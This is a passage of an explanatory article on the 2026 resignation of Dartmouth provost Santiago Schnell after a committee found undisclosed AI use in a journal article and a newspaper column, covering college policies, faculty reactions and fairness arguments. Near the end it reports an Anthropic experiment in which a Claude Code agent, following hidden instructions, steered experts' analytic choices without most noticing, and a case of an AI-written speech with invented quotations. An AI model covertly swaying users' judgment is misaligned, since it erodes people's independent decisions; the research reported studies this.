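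The chemistry article is clearly scholarship. The Post column is a less obvious fit, but a provost's essay on cheating surely has something to do with academic integrity. The principle is so general that the committee could have applied it to the missing disclosures, the incomplete email to the journal or the withheld logs. In the summary, the committee named all three policies without matching any to a particular act.

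Dartmouth assigns primary responsibility for the principle to the Office of the Provost, so Schnell led the office responsible for one of the standards that the committee said he fell short of. This gives some weight to Beilock's remark in her letter that leaders must "model the transparency and human judgment" they expect from students and scholars.

### The medical school's professionalism policy

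The committee's third standard comes from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine. Schnell is a mathematician, but the provost's page on Dartmouth's website lists him as an adjunct professor of biochemistry and cell biology and of biomedical data science, fields taught at the medical school. Geisel's *Professional Expectations for Individuals Holding Academic Titles at Geisel* requires members of the academic community to follow Dartmouth's professionalism policies no matter who employs them, so they also apply to adjuncts whose main job is elsewhere.

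Geisel School of Medicine's *Policy on Expectations for Professionalism for Faculty, Non-Faculty Academics, and Staff* (2021) comes closest to describing what Schnell did. It requires "full, truthful and accurate information" in reports and representations, including scholarship, and requires people to credit others' work. It extends similar principles to every medium, including opinion pieces, so it covers both journal articles and newspaper columns.

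It is less clear whether an LLM counts as one of the "others" who deserve credit. Geisel approved the policy in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, and it was presumably written with colleagues and students in mind. The duty to give full and accurate information doesn't depend on the answer, because an author can mislead readers about how he produced a text without taking credit from anyone.

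The policy covers conduct in connection with a person's role at Geisel, but Schnell's Post column was about universities in general. The chemistry article isn't obviously connected with his positions at the medical school either. In one of his prompts, he told Claude that the paper was "not biological, but rather chemical." The committee may have seen a connection that its summary doesn't explain, or it may have treated the policy as a general guide to how a Dartmouth professor should behave.

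### Did Dartmouth need a rule about AI?

According to The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026), some scholars objected that Dartmouth lacked clear rules. One compared AI in higher education to the Wild West and asked who "can hang a man" there.

The objection is reasonable for the three policies, since a professor who read them all would not learn whether he could ask Claude to fix his code or whether he had to tell anyone. But in May 2026 the college's technology office published an updated set of nine guidelines for employees on using generative AI at work, according to The Dartmouth's *‘Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer’* (2026). The committee did not include these guidelines among the standards in its summary.

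The objection is much weaker against the rest of the findings. Wiley and the Washington Post had rules on AI, and Schnell had agreed to publish with both. No one needs an AI policy to know that an answer to the president or a journal should be complete. The lack of a Dartmouth rule would have been a better defense if the college had criticized him for using AI where the publisher had no rule against it.

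### Would a student have broken the rules?

Palmer reported that students and faculty had argued that Schnell violated the honor code, which Palmer described as requiring students to acknowledge generative AI in their coursework. That requirement appears in Dartmouth's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework*, which apply to undergraduates and some visiting students. Schnell could not have broken those guidelines, but they show what the college expected of the students his office was supposed to guide.

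Suppose an instructor borrows the Post's rule and tells the class that AI may not create or manipulate their essays. A student writes an essay, asks ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and hands it in. Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Policy for Undergraduate Students in the Arts and Sciences* defines cheating to include using generative AI beyond what the instructor permits. The student has therefore broken the rules, even if every idea in the essay was her own.

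Another instructor follows Wiley and allows AI as long as students acknowledge anything beyond general editing. A student has Claude correct the code for his lab report and make a graph, and he doesn't mention it. Under the coursework guidelines, he could face discipline for not acknowledging Claude, although he was allowed to use it. If the instructor had set no AI policy, the student would have broken the college's default ban just by using Claude.

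Schnell's explanation that he had not checked the journal's new instructions would not have excused a student. Under the coursework guidelines, "failure to clarify course expectations is not an acceptable justification" for a violation. The honor policy also covers unintentional violations caused by "carelessness, ignorance, or negligence," although intent can affect how the college responds. Students may not assume that permission in one class carries over to another, even when the same person teaches both. Likewise, an author who publishes with both Wiley and the Post should not assume that what one permits, the other does too.

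Coursework differs from published writing because instructors assign essays partly to make students practice writing, which gives them a reason to forbid AI that a chemistry journal lacks. Readers of a journal mostly want to know whether the results are right. This difference is a good argument for giving professors more freedom to use AI, but not for excusing them from acknowledging it when a publisher asks. Under the undergraduate honor policy, faculty should set an example by "modeling integrity in their work."

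### What "fell short" means without a complaint

In its summary, the committee used the word "violation" for the rules of both publishers, but wrote that Schnell "fell short of the standards" in the three Dartmouth policies. Beilock had asked whether his AI use "would" constitute a violation of Dartmouth policy. The softer phrase fits the committee's statement that it was not following the procedures for deciding complaints under those policies.

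Geisel School of Medicine's procedure shows what a formal case might have involved. Anyone may file a complaint. If it is serious enough for discipline, the professor normally receives written notice within 30 days and then has 30 days to respond. The dean may appoint an investigator, whom the professor can challenge for bias, and the investigation normally takes up to 60 days. The professor can bring an adviser to meetings, name witnesses and answer the preliminary findings before they become final. The investigator then decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred, and the dean has 30 days to announce any action.

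A case that used all of that time would last about five months, while the committee reported 32 days after Beilock convened it. The committee was not acting under the Geisel policy, so that policy did not require it to let Schnell challenge its members or respond to a draft. The right to object to an investigator might have mattered to him, since the chair was his predecessor and another member had helped choose Schnell for the job. But the committee said he did not take up its request to meet.

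A formal case could also have led to penalties, ranging from a letter of reprimand to removal from an administrative position or loss of a tenured post. Serious discipline requires "adequate cause" under a separate agreement on academic freedom and tenure. The committee did not have to decide whether Schnell's conduct met that test.

The ordinary procedures also depend partly on the provost. Under the Geisel policy, reports of possible research misconduct go to the provost or the vice provost for research, and the provost settles disputes over who handles some complaints about people with joint appointments. A complaint against Schnell might have reached his own office. That may be one reason Beilock set up a separate committee, although she could instead have asked someone outside the provost's office to run the usual procedure.

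## Why did he resign, and what did Dartmouth do next?

Schnell resigned on October 28, 2026, the day after the committee delivered its report. Beilock wrote that he did so "out of respect for his colleagues and the institution." He had remained in office through a month of calls for his dismissal, so it was probably the report that made it too hard for him to stay.

### Calls for his dismissal

The student newspaper published its investigation on September 21. By September 24, Warner had reported senior Eli Moyse's argument that Schnell should be fired over the Post column. Palmer reported that by September 29 faculty members were calling for his firing too. She wrote of "some students and faculty" without giving a number, so it is hard to tell how many people on campus agreed.

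Schnell's critics mostly complained of a double standard. Dartmouth students may not use AI for coursework unless the instructor allows it, yet Schnell had used it on a column for a newspaper that did not allow it. Using AI was common among provosts, since 71 percent of the chief academic officers in the Inside Higher Ed survey that Palmer cites said they used it in their work.

Some of the anger may have been based on a claim that went beyond the evidence. Palmer wrote that Schnell had used AI tools "to generate" the Post essay, which was more than he had admitted. A reader who thought ChatGPT had written the whole column would have had more reason to want him gone.

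Schnell's undisclosed AI use also fit a complaint that people at Dartmouth had been making for months about secrecy around AI. In May 2026, a chemistry professor testing whether Claude could grade student work accidentally released student information to the campus through the college's Claude portal. The Dartmouth's *Information, Technology and Consulting office publishes guidelines* (2026) reports that students and faculty were still worried that month that AI use on campus was not "transparent." Many professors already resented how the administration had handled the Anthropic deal, which Schnell had announced to them.

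### Beilock's message and the campus discussion

Beilock responded on September 25, four days after the student newspaper's article, with a message titled "A Review and a Community Conversation on AI." The title referred to the committee's investigation of Schnell and a planned discussion of AI at Dartmouth more generally.

Setting up a review let Beilock avoid deciding immediately whether to keep Schnell. She could tell people who wanted him fired that the committee would report in less than a month, and he could stay in office until then. But she also wrote that she expected senior leaders to hold themselves to "the highest standards," and reminded the campus of this in her October letter on Dartmouth's website. It would then have been awkward to keep a provost after her own committee found that he had fallen short of three college policies.

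Beilock said nearly 400 people came to the Hanover Inn, a hotel on campus, in October to discuss AI in higher education. She described the evening as a chance to "grapple with difficult questions." It is unclear how much of the discussion was about Schnell. The turnout shows that many people cared about AI on campus, but some presumably came because they liked the technology or wanted to know the rules, rather than to criticize him.

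### What could a vote of no confidence do?

Faculty members also planned a vote of no confidence in Schnell, though it is unclear who called it or when it was to be held. In such a vote, professors declare that they no longer trust someone to lead, but the vote doesn't remove that person from office.

The General Faculty, which includes all four of the college's faculties, could hold a vote like this. Under Dartmouth College's (2025) rules, its steering committee must call a meeting if at least 75 members petition for one, or if two-thirds of the eligible voters in any one of the four faculties request it. The petition is by far the easier route. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences alone has roughly 600 members, so two-thirds of it would be about 400 people.

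The petition must state the purpose of the meeting, so Schnell would have known in advance that it was about him. The president normally presides and the provost fills in, so Schnell would have chaired the debate about himself if Beilock had been absent.

General Faculty resolutions are only advisory, even for the four faculties. The professors could therefore have embarrassed Schnell and pressured Beilock, but the administration would still have decided whether he kept his job.

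Beilock knew from experience that a leader can survive a hostile vote. On May 20, 2024, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 183 to 163 to censure her over her response to a campus protest on May 1, according to The Dartmouth's *Dartmouth faculty votes 183* (2024). A censure condemns a person's actions, while a vote of no confidence is about whether that person should keep leading. Beilock was still president more than two years later.

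Cornell's Faculty Senate went further on November 6, 2026, nine days after Schnell resigned, voting 75 to 50 to declare no confidence in the university's top leaders. The vote came after a former student said in a lawsuit that she had been gang raped at a fraternity. The Associated Press called the vote "a symbolic gesture" in a story KSL published as *Cornell faculty vote 'no confidence' in university leadership*. The chair of Cornell's board acknowledged the anger on campus but supported what the leaders were doing.

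A provost is probably more vulnerable to such a vote than a president, who answers to a board of trustees that may not care much what professors think. A provost answers to the president and needs the faculty's cooperation on budgets and teaching nearly every day. A lopsided vote against Schnell would have made his job harder even if Beilock had wanted to keep him. His resignation made the vote pointless. He may have left partly to avoid it, but there is no direct evidence of that.

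### The resignation

Beilock announced the resignation in a campus email on the afternoon of Wednesday, October 28, according to the local newspaper's report, *Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell resigns over AI use* (Hughes, 2026). She wrote that Schnell was also leaving the university, adding, "This was his decision."

That sentence rules out a formal dismissal, but not much else. Schnell might have decided to resign without any prompting. Beilock might also have told him that she would remove him if he stayed, and resigning would still have been his decision in the ordinary sense. Employers often let senior people resign rather than fire them because it is quicker and less humiliating. Nothing public shows which happened at Dartmouth.

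The committee recommended no disciplinary action, so Beilock could have accepted its report, asked Schnell to correct his disclosures and kept him as provost. But she would then have had to explain why someone who was "not forthcoming" with her own committee should keep running the office responsible for academic integrity.

Schnell was leaving the university entirely, giving up his faculty appointments in mathematics and at the medical school as well as the provost's job. Provosts commonly hold faculty appointments and can return to teaching and research when they step down, as David Kotz, the computer science professor who chaired the committee, had done.

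His departure also spared Dartmouth a difficult decision. Removing a provost is much easier than removing a tenured professor. If Schnell had stepped down as provost but stayed as a professor, someone might have filed a complaint under the policies the committee cited. The college would then have had to decide whether he had violated them, which the committee had not done.

Beilock did not say in her letter when Schnell would leave, whether he would receive severance pay or what would happen to his research at Dartmouth. It is also unclear whether he and the college signed an agreement. Such agreements sometimes limit what each side may say in public, which could explain why the announcement was brief and why Schnell refers reporters to his lawyers. But he might also do that without an agreement, because a lawyer told him not to comment.

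Beilock's letter included one sentence thanking Schnell for his leadership. She also wished him well but did not mention anything he had achieved as provost. A month later, sociologist Anne Hendershott called the letter "dismissive" in a defense of Schnell published by the Catholic magazine Crisis (Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*).

Schnell's lawyers did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News. Executives often hire lawyers to negotiate a departure, so having them does not mean he was planning to sue. It is unclear whether he has since taken another job, started any legal action or explained publicly why he left.

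### An interim provost until 2028

In the same letter, Beilock named Matthew Delmont as interim provost. Delmont, a historian of African American life and the civil rights movement, was already an associate dean for international and interdisciplinary studies in the School of Arts and Sciences. He has written six books, including *Half American*, which won the Anisfield-Wolf Book Award.

The interim provost's appointment lasts through June 2028, about 20 months. Schnell, the permanent provost he replaced, served for less than 16. Beilock did not explain the length of the appointment or announce a search for a permanent successor. A long interim term gives the college time to search carefully, and the faculty won't have to get used to a third provost within a year or so.

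Beilock had a replacement, Delmont, ready one day after the committee reported. She may have recruited him quickly or asked him earlier in case Schnell had to leave. Asking him earlier would have been sensible while Schnell was under review, and it wouldn't show that she had already decided to remove Schnell.

Delmont took over an office that was already doing a good deal of AI work. On September 4, the provost's office had announced three fellows to work on issues including AI and international partnerships, according to a Dartmouth news page. The agreement with Anthropic also remained, and Beilock gave no sign in her letter that she wanted to retreat from it. She wrote about "keeping Dartmouth at the forefront of AI" and presented Schnell's case as a lesson about how leaders should behave.

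### The conference and the student survey

The conference "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?" opened on October 29, the day after the announcement. Dartmouth had organized it to mark the anniversary of the 1956 workshop. Beilock said it would bring together people excited about AI and people who question how it is used.

On October 30, the economist Bruce Sacerdote presented a survey of more than 1,500 Dartmouth students and 1,000 college students across the country. Students said they used AI mostly to learn but thought others used it to cut corners, according to Dartmouth College's *Dartmouth Survey Reveals What Students Think About AI* (2026).

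| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Share of peers they think do it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problem sets | 11% | 49% |
| Copying and pasting text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
| Drafting essays (Dartmouth undergraduates) | 17% | 63% |

The two columns can't both be right. Students may be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both, and a survey based on self-reports can't show which. But the suspicion has effects even if it is exaggerated. Thirty-nine percent of the college students felt pressure to use AI because their peers did.

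Seventy percent said that AI had made take-home work unfair. That supports Schnell's proposal in the Post that colleges should certify unaided work separately.

Dartmouth students were more likely than students nationally to say that AI can hurt writing skills (92 percent against 84 percent) and that AI skills would be critical to their careers (74 percent against 55 percent). A college that banned AI or simply promoted it would therefore disappoint many of the same students.

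The researchers collected the answers between June and September, so most or all of the students answered before the campus dispute over Schnell peaked. The survey can't show whether his case made them more suspicious of one another or of the administration. Sacerdote and his colleagues plan to repeat the survey over several years, which might help answer that question.

### AI rules for faculty and staff

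Beilock wrote that Dartmouth would "establish shared AI norms" through conversation and debate, but she gave no timetable and did not say whether the norms would be binding. She did not announce a new AI rule for employees when Schnell resigned, and it is unclear whether the college has changed its rules since.

The closest thing Dartmouth had was the nine workplace guidelines from May 2026. Under these guidelines, The Dartmouth reported, people should know what data they may put into an AI chat, keep humans involved in important decisions and "document AI's role in your work." The college emailed them to the campus in its official newsletter on May 13.

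The advice to document AI's role is relevant to Schnell's case, but it may not have solved the problem. If a professor has Claude correct the code for a paper and records this only in her own project notes, the journal and its readers still don't know about it. A rule aimed at what happened with the chemistry article would have to require her to check and follow the publisher's disclosure policy.

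## Was the outcome fair?

Schnell's departure is easier to defend as a response to what the committee said about his candor than as a punishment for using AI. Public debate often treats the two as the same issue. His critics say a provost has to follow the kind of rules his office expects students to follow. The sociologist Anne Hendershott says Dartmouth scapegoated him for using a technology it promotes. Schnell says the ideas were his and AI only helped him express them.

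### Three possible wrongs

Schnell might have done wrong by using AI, by not disclosing it, or by being evasive when people asked. Someone can do one of these without doing all three. A researcher who has Claude fix her code and says so in the paper has used AI, but there is little to object to. If she forgets to mention Claude but answers fully when the editor asks, she has failed to disclose it without being evasive.

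| Possible wrong | The case against Schnell | His best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | The Post did not allow AI in guest columns | Wiley allowed it, and Dartmouth gave him a Claude account |
| Not disclosing it | The committee found that he published both pieces without the disclosures required | He thought Wiley's rule did not cover what he had done |
| Being evasive | According to the committee, he left Claude out of his email to the journal and did not provide his personal AI logs | He told Semafor and the student newspaper that he used AI, and let the committee inspect his laptop |

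An author can usually fix a missing disclosure by supplying it later. Evasiveness is more serious in a provost than in most authors, because the president and deans have to rely on what he tells them. But Schnell has said the least publicly about the charge of evasiveness, and he has not explained why he withheld the logs.

### The double standard

The students and faculty who wanted Schnell fired mostly argued from consistency, complaining of what Palmer called a "perceived double standard."

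The best reply is that students and professionals write for different reasons. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches policy writing, calls his assignments "gym tasks, not work tasks," in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). He assigns memos so that students practice making and revising arguments, not because the world needs more memos, and students get no practice if an LLM writes the memos for them. On this view, a provost isn't a hypocrite for polishing his prose with ChatGPT even if his students may not use it.

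This is a good answer to the complaint that Schnell used AI at all. It doesn't justify his failure to disclose it, because students have to acknowledge AI use even when an instructor allows it.

The double standard would also have made Schnell's job harder. A student disciplined for not acknowledging that Claude corrected the code in her lab report could point out that the provost had done much the same in a journal and kept his position. The college could answer that his case was different, but it would have to do so each time a student raised the comparison.

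This argument supports his leaving the provost's office, but not his giving up his professorship. Many professors have no responsibility for students' integrity beyond their own classes. Beilock described the decision to leave as Schnell's, so the college may never have asked him to leave the faculty.

If a provost should face the same rules as everyone else, he should also have the same chance to contest a charge. Schnell resigned before anyone heard a formal case against him. The objection that this was unfair is weaker because he did not meet the committee when it asked.

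### Was he a scapegoat?

Hendershott argues that Dartmouth spent years promoting AI and then sacrificed its provost for embracing it "more enthusiastically than Dartmouth was prepared to embrace." She is largely right about the college's enthusiasm. According to NHPR's *How Dartmouth is rolling out AI on campus faster than other colleges* (2026), the Boston Globe found that Dartmouth had rolled out AI faster than most colleges, with projects including a chatbot for students struggling with their mental health.

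A college can promote AI and still expect people to say when they have used it. Dobson's report recommended making Dartmouth an "AI-native university," and he disclosed in it how he had used ChatGPT to sort survey comments. Schnell could have added a similar note to the chemistry article without being any less enthusiastic about AI.

Hendershott also compares AI editing to human editing. The copy editor of her ninth book corrected her grammar, caught wrong dates and percentages, pointed out unclear arguments and rewrote parts of some sentences, but the ideas remained hers. She writes that if she had asked AI for the same changes, she might have met a fate like Schnell's. She distinguishes "outsourcing thought" from "refining expression" and says that Schnell, who speaks and writes in five languages, used AI mainly to refine his expression.

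The analogy to a human editor is fair for much of AI's work on prose. If an editor can smooth a sentence without becoming its author, it is hard to see why a sentence smoothed by ChatGPT would be any less Schnell's. The analogy fits the chemistry article poorly, though, because copy editors don't normally repair an author's code or generate figures. Hendershott and her editor also went through several rounds of edits with tracked changes, so she could see and answer every correction. The public record doesn't show whether Schnell checked Claude's changes as carefully.

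Readers also expect a book to have had a copy editor, but they had no reason to expect ChatGPT in a Post column, because the newspaper did not allow it.

Hendershott complains that critics, including Beilock, cared about whether AI was used and not about what it did. That is true of some critics but less true of the committee, which listed editing, code and figures separately and compared them with the publishers' rules.

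She also says that nothing in the public record suggests AI supplied Schnell's expertise, findings or judgment. That is a reasonable description, but the record is thin partly because Schnell did not provide his ChatGPT logs, which might have proved her right.

A scapegoat takes the blame for what others did too, so Hendershott's word would fit much better if several other Dartmouth administrators had also failed to disclose AI use. The report can't show whether they had, because Beilock asked the committee to examine only Schnell's writing.

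### "The ideas were mine"

Schnell's defense was that the ideas were his and that he took full responsibility for anything he signed. The blog The Floating Continent denies that taking responsibility makes someone the author. It compares Schnell with Indradhanush Gupta, a software engineer who stopped listing Claude as a co-author of his code because he thought sharing the credit would let him shirk responsibility for mistakes. The blog responds that a programmer can credit the tool and still choose to be responsible for the program.

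That seems right, and it removes the best reason for not disclosing the AI use. Schnell could have taken responsibility for every sentence of the chemistry article and still told readers that Claude had worked on it.

The blog also describes a remedy that the computer scientist Carson Gross proposed for software. A programmer writes a description of what the program should do and saves it with the code an LLM produced from it, so that anyone can see what the human intended and what the machine added. A columnist could likewise keep the draft they wrote before using ChatGPT, as evidence for the claim "the ideas were mine".

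The economist Johan Fourie (2026) came closer to ordinary disclosure in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, where he names three Claude models and OpenAI's Codex and says he used them to map the literature, do mathematical derivations, draft and revise. He also describes how he checked the output and accepts responsibility for any errors. He probably used AI more in his paper than Schnell has admitted using it in his own, but readers can take that into account when they judge Fourie's.

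Fourie's argument also supports Schnell's case. If writing can contribute to thinking "without being identical to it," as Fourie says, an author can have AI write some of the prose and still be the source of the ideas. The opposite view is that people work out what they think by writing. The Effective Altruism Forum post *why you should almost never use ai to write anything* quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who says half the ideas in an essay come to him while he is writing it. On Graham's view, a writer who lets an LLM produce the prose loses those ideas or gets the LLM's instead. Schnell says he prepared drafts before turning to AI. If so, he did at least some of that thinking himself.

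Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, doubts an assumption that both sides share, that writers know which ideas are theirs. He writes a newsletter on how AI is changing work and thinking, and noticed that Schnell and the investor Stanley Druckenmiller defended themselves in essentially the same way. He points out that each task Schnell said he did himself, such as evaluating evidence or deciding what appears, involves "dozens of tiny judgment calls." An AI tool can influence those long before anyone asks it for a paragraph. His main evidence is an experiment by Anthropic.

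### The Anthropic experiment

For *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who practice causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each had to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advice service for its members, estimate how much the service raised productivity, and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, they worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

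Each participant faced five decisions, and either option was defensible. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
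| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Participants did not know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and switch if the data clearly favored the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. They would have done so about half the time by chance, so comparing participants whose agents favored opposite options is a better way to measure the agent's influence. People were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. Those who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

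The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which may have been chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices seem to have influenced the final recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the agent's leanings on the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. That analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point gap.

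Afterward, most participants accurately remembered what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation came more from them than from the agent. But when they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

The 15 percent is less damning than it looks. The researchers had asked people to justify their choices, and people justifying a statistical method normally talk about the method, not about who suggested it. Some may also have found the agent's argument convincing, which is a good reason to repeat it. The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic was studying its own product, though the result does not make that product look good.

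Following the agent was not necessarily foolish either. The Chinese site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The coin flips decided what the agent favored but not who worked with one, so differences between the people may explain some of that gap.

### What the experiment says about Schnell's defense

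Requarth acknowledges that the experiment was about data analysis, not writing, but thinks it applies to any expert judgment. The most relevant result for Schnell is probably that participants who had already taken a position often switched sides. He says he brought ChatGPT a draft, so he would have had a position before it offered one.

Something similar could easily happen with a column. Suppose a writer's draft gives two reasons for a policy, and he asks ChatGPT to refine the argument. It suggests leading with the second reason and dropping a concession. He agrees, and a month later he remembers planning the whole column himself, when in fact he planned nearly all of it.

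Experience may not prevent this. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers showed real estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price influenced them as much as it did undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Similarly, 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the AI agent's influence in the Anthropic experiment.

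None of this shows that ChatGPT changed Schnell's ideas. The participants' agent was set up to argue for a side, and outsiders don't know what ChatGPT told Schnell. The experiment does make his assurance weaker evidence, because an author could feel just as certain and be wrong about where his reasons came from. It also makes his sincerity more plausible, so his critics can't use it to show that he was lying.

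If ChatGPT persuades a scholar of a conclusion, the conclusion is still the scholar's own. Scholars often change their minds after talking to colleagues, and then thank those colleagues in the acknowledgments.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That is a problem for disclosure rules that ask authors to estimate how far AI shaped their conclusions, but much less of one for rules that ask which tools they used and for what. Schnell may not have known how ChatGPT affected his thinking, but he knew he had opened both ChatGPT and Claude.

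### Why common use does not settle the matter

Many other administrators and researchers use AI in their work, as Schnell did. In Inside Higher Ed's 2026 survey of chief academic officers, which Palmer cites, 71 percent said they used AI in their work and 65 percent used it to draft communications to faculty, staff or students. Of 1,260 social scientists who answered a survey for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81 percent had tried AI in their research. They used it most often for code and next most often for editing prose, which is close to the use Schnell described to the chemistry journal. Only a third of those who used AI had ever drafted prose with it. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered Claude accounts, so they may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

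These figures are a good answer to anyone who thinks that using AI made Schnell unfit to be provost, since most provosts would be unfit by that standard. They provide little evidence about disclosure, because the provosts reported whether they used AI, not whether they told readers, and publishers' rules don't apply to internal memos. A practice can also be common and still require disclosure. Most scientists receive funding, for example, and journals require them to name their funders.

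Disclosure matters to readers even when AI use is ordinary. Boudry (2026), in *Show Us the Prompts*, argues that AI prose exploits the charity of readers, who will work at a difficult sentence because they assume somebody meant something by it. His example is the rector of Ghent University, who he says had ChatGPT write her inaugural address. Three of its four quotations were invented. Schnell's case is milder because the committee did not accuse him of anything like that, but his readers also assumed that somebody meant what they were reading.

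The outcome looks harsher because many authors use AI, few of those writing in newspapers disclose it, and hardly any lose their jobs. Schnell came under scrutiny because Semafor happened to test a month of guest columns that included his. Requarth notes that Druckenmiller's editor vouched for him and "everyone moved on." Schnell was unlucky to be caught when so many others were not, but luck had much less to do with how he later answered Beilock, the journal and the committee.
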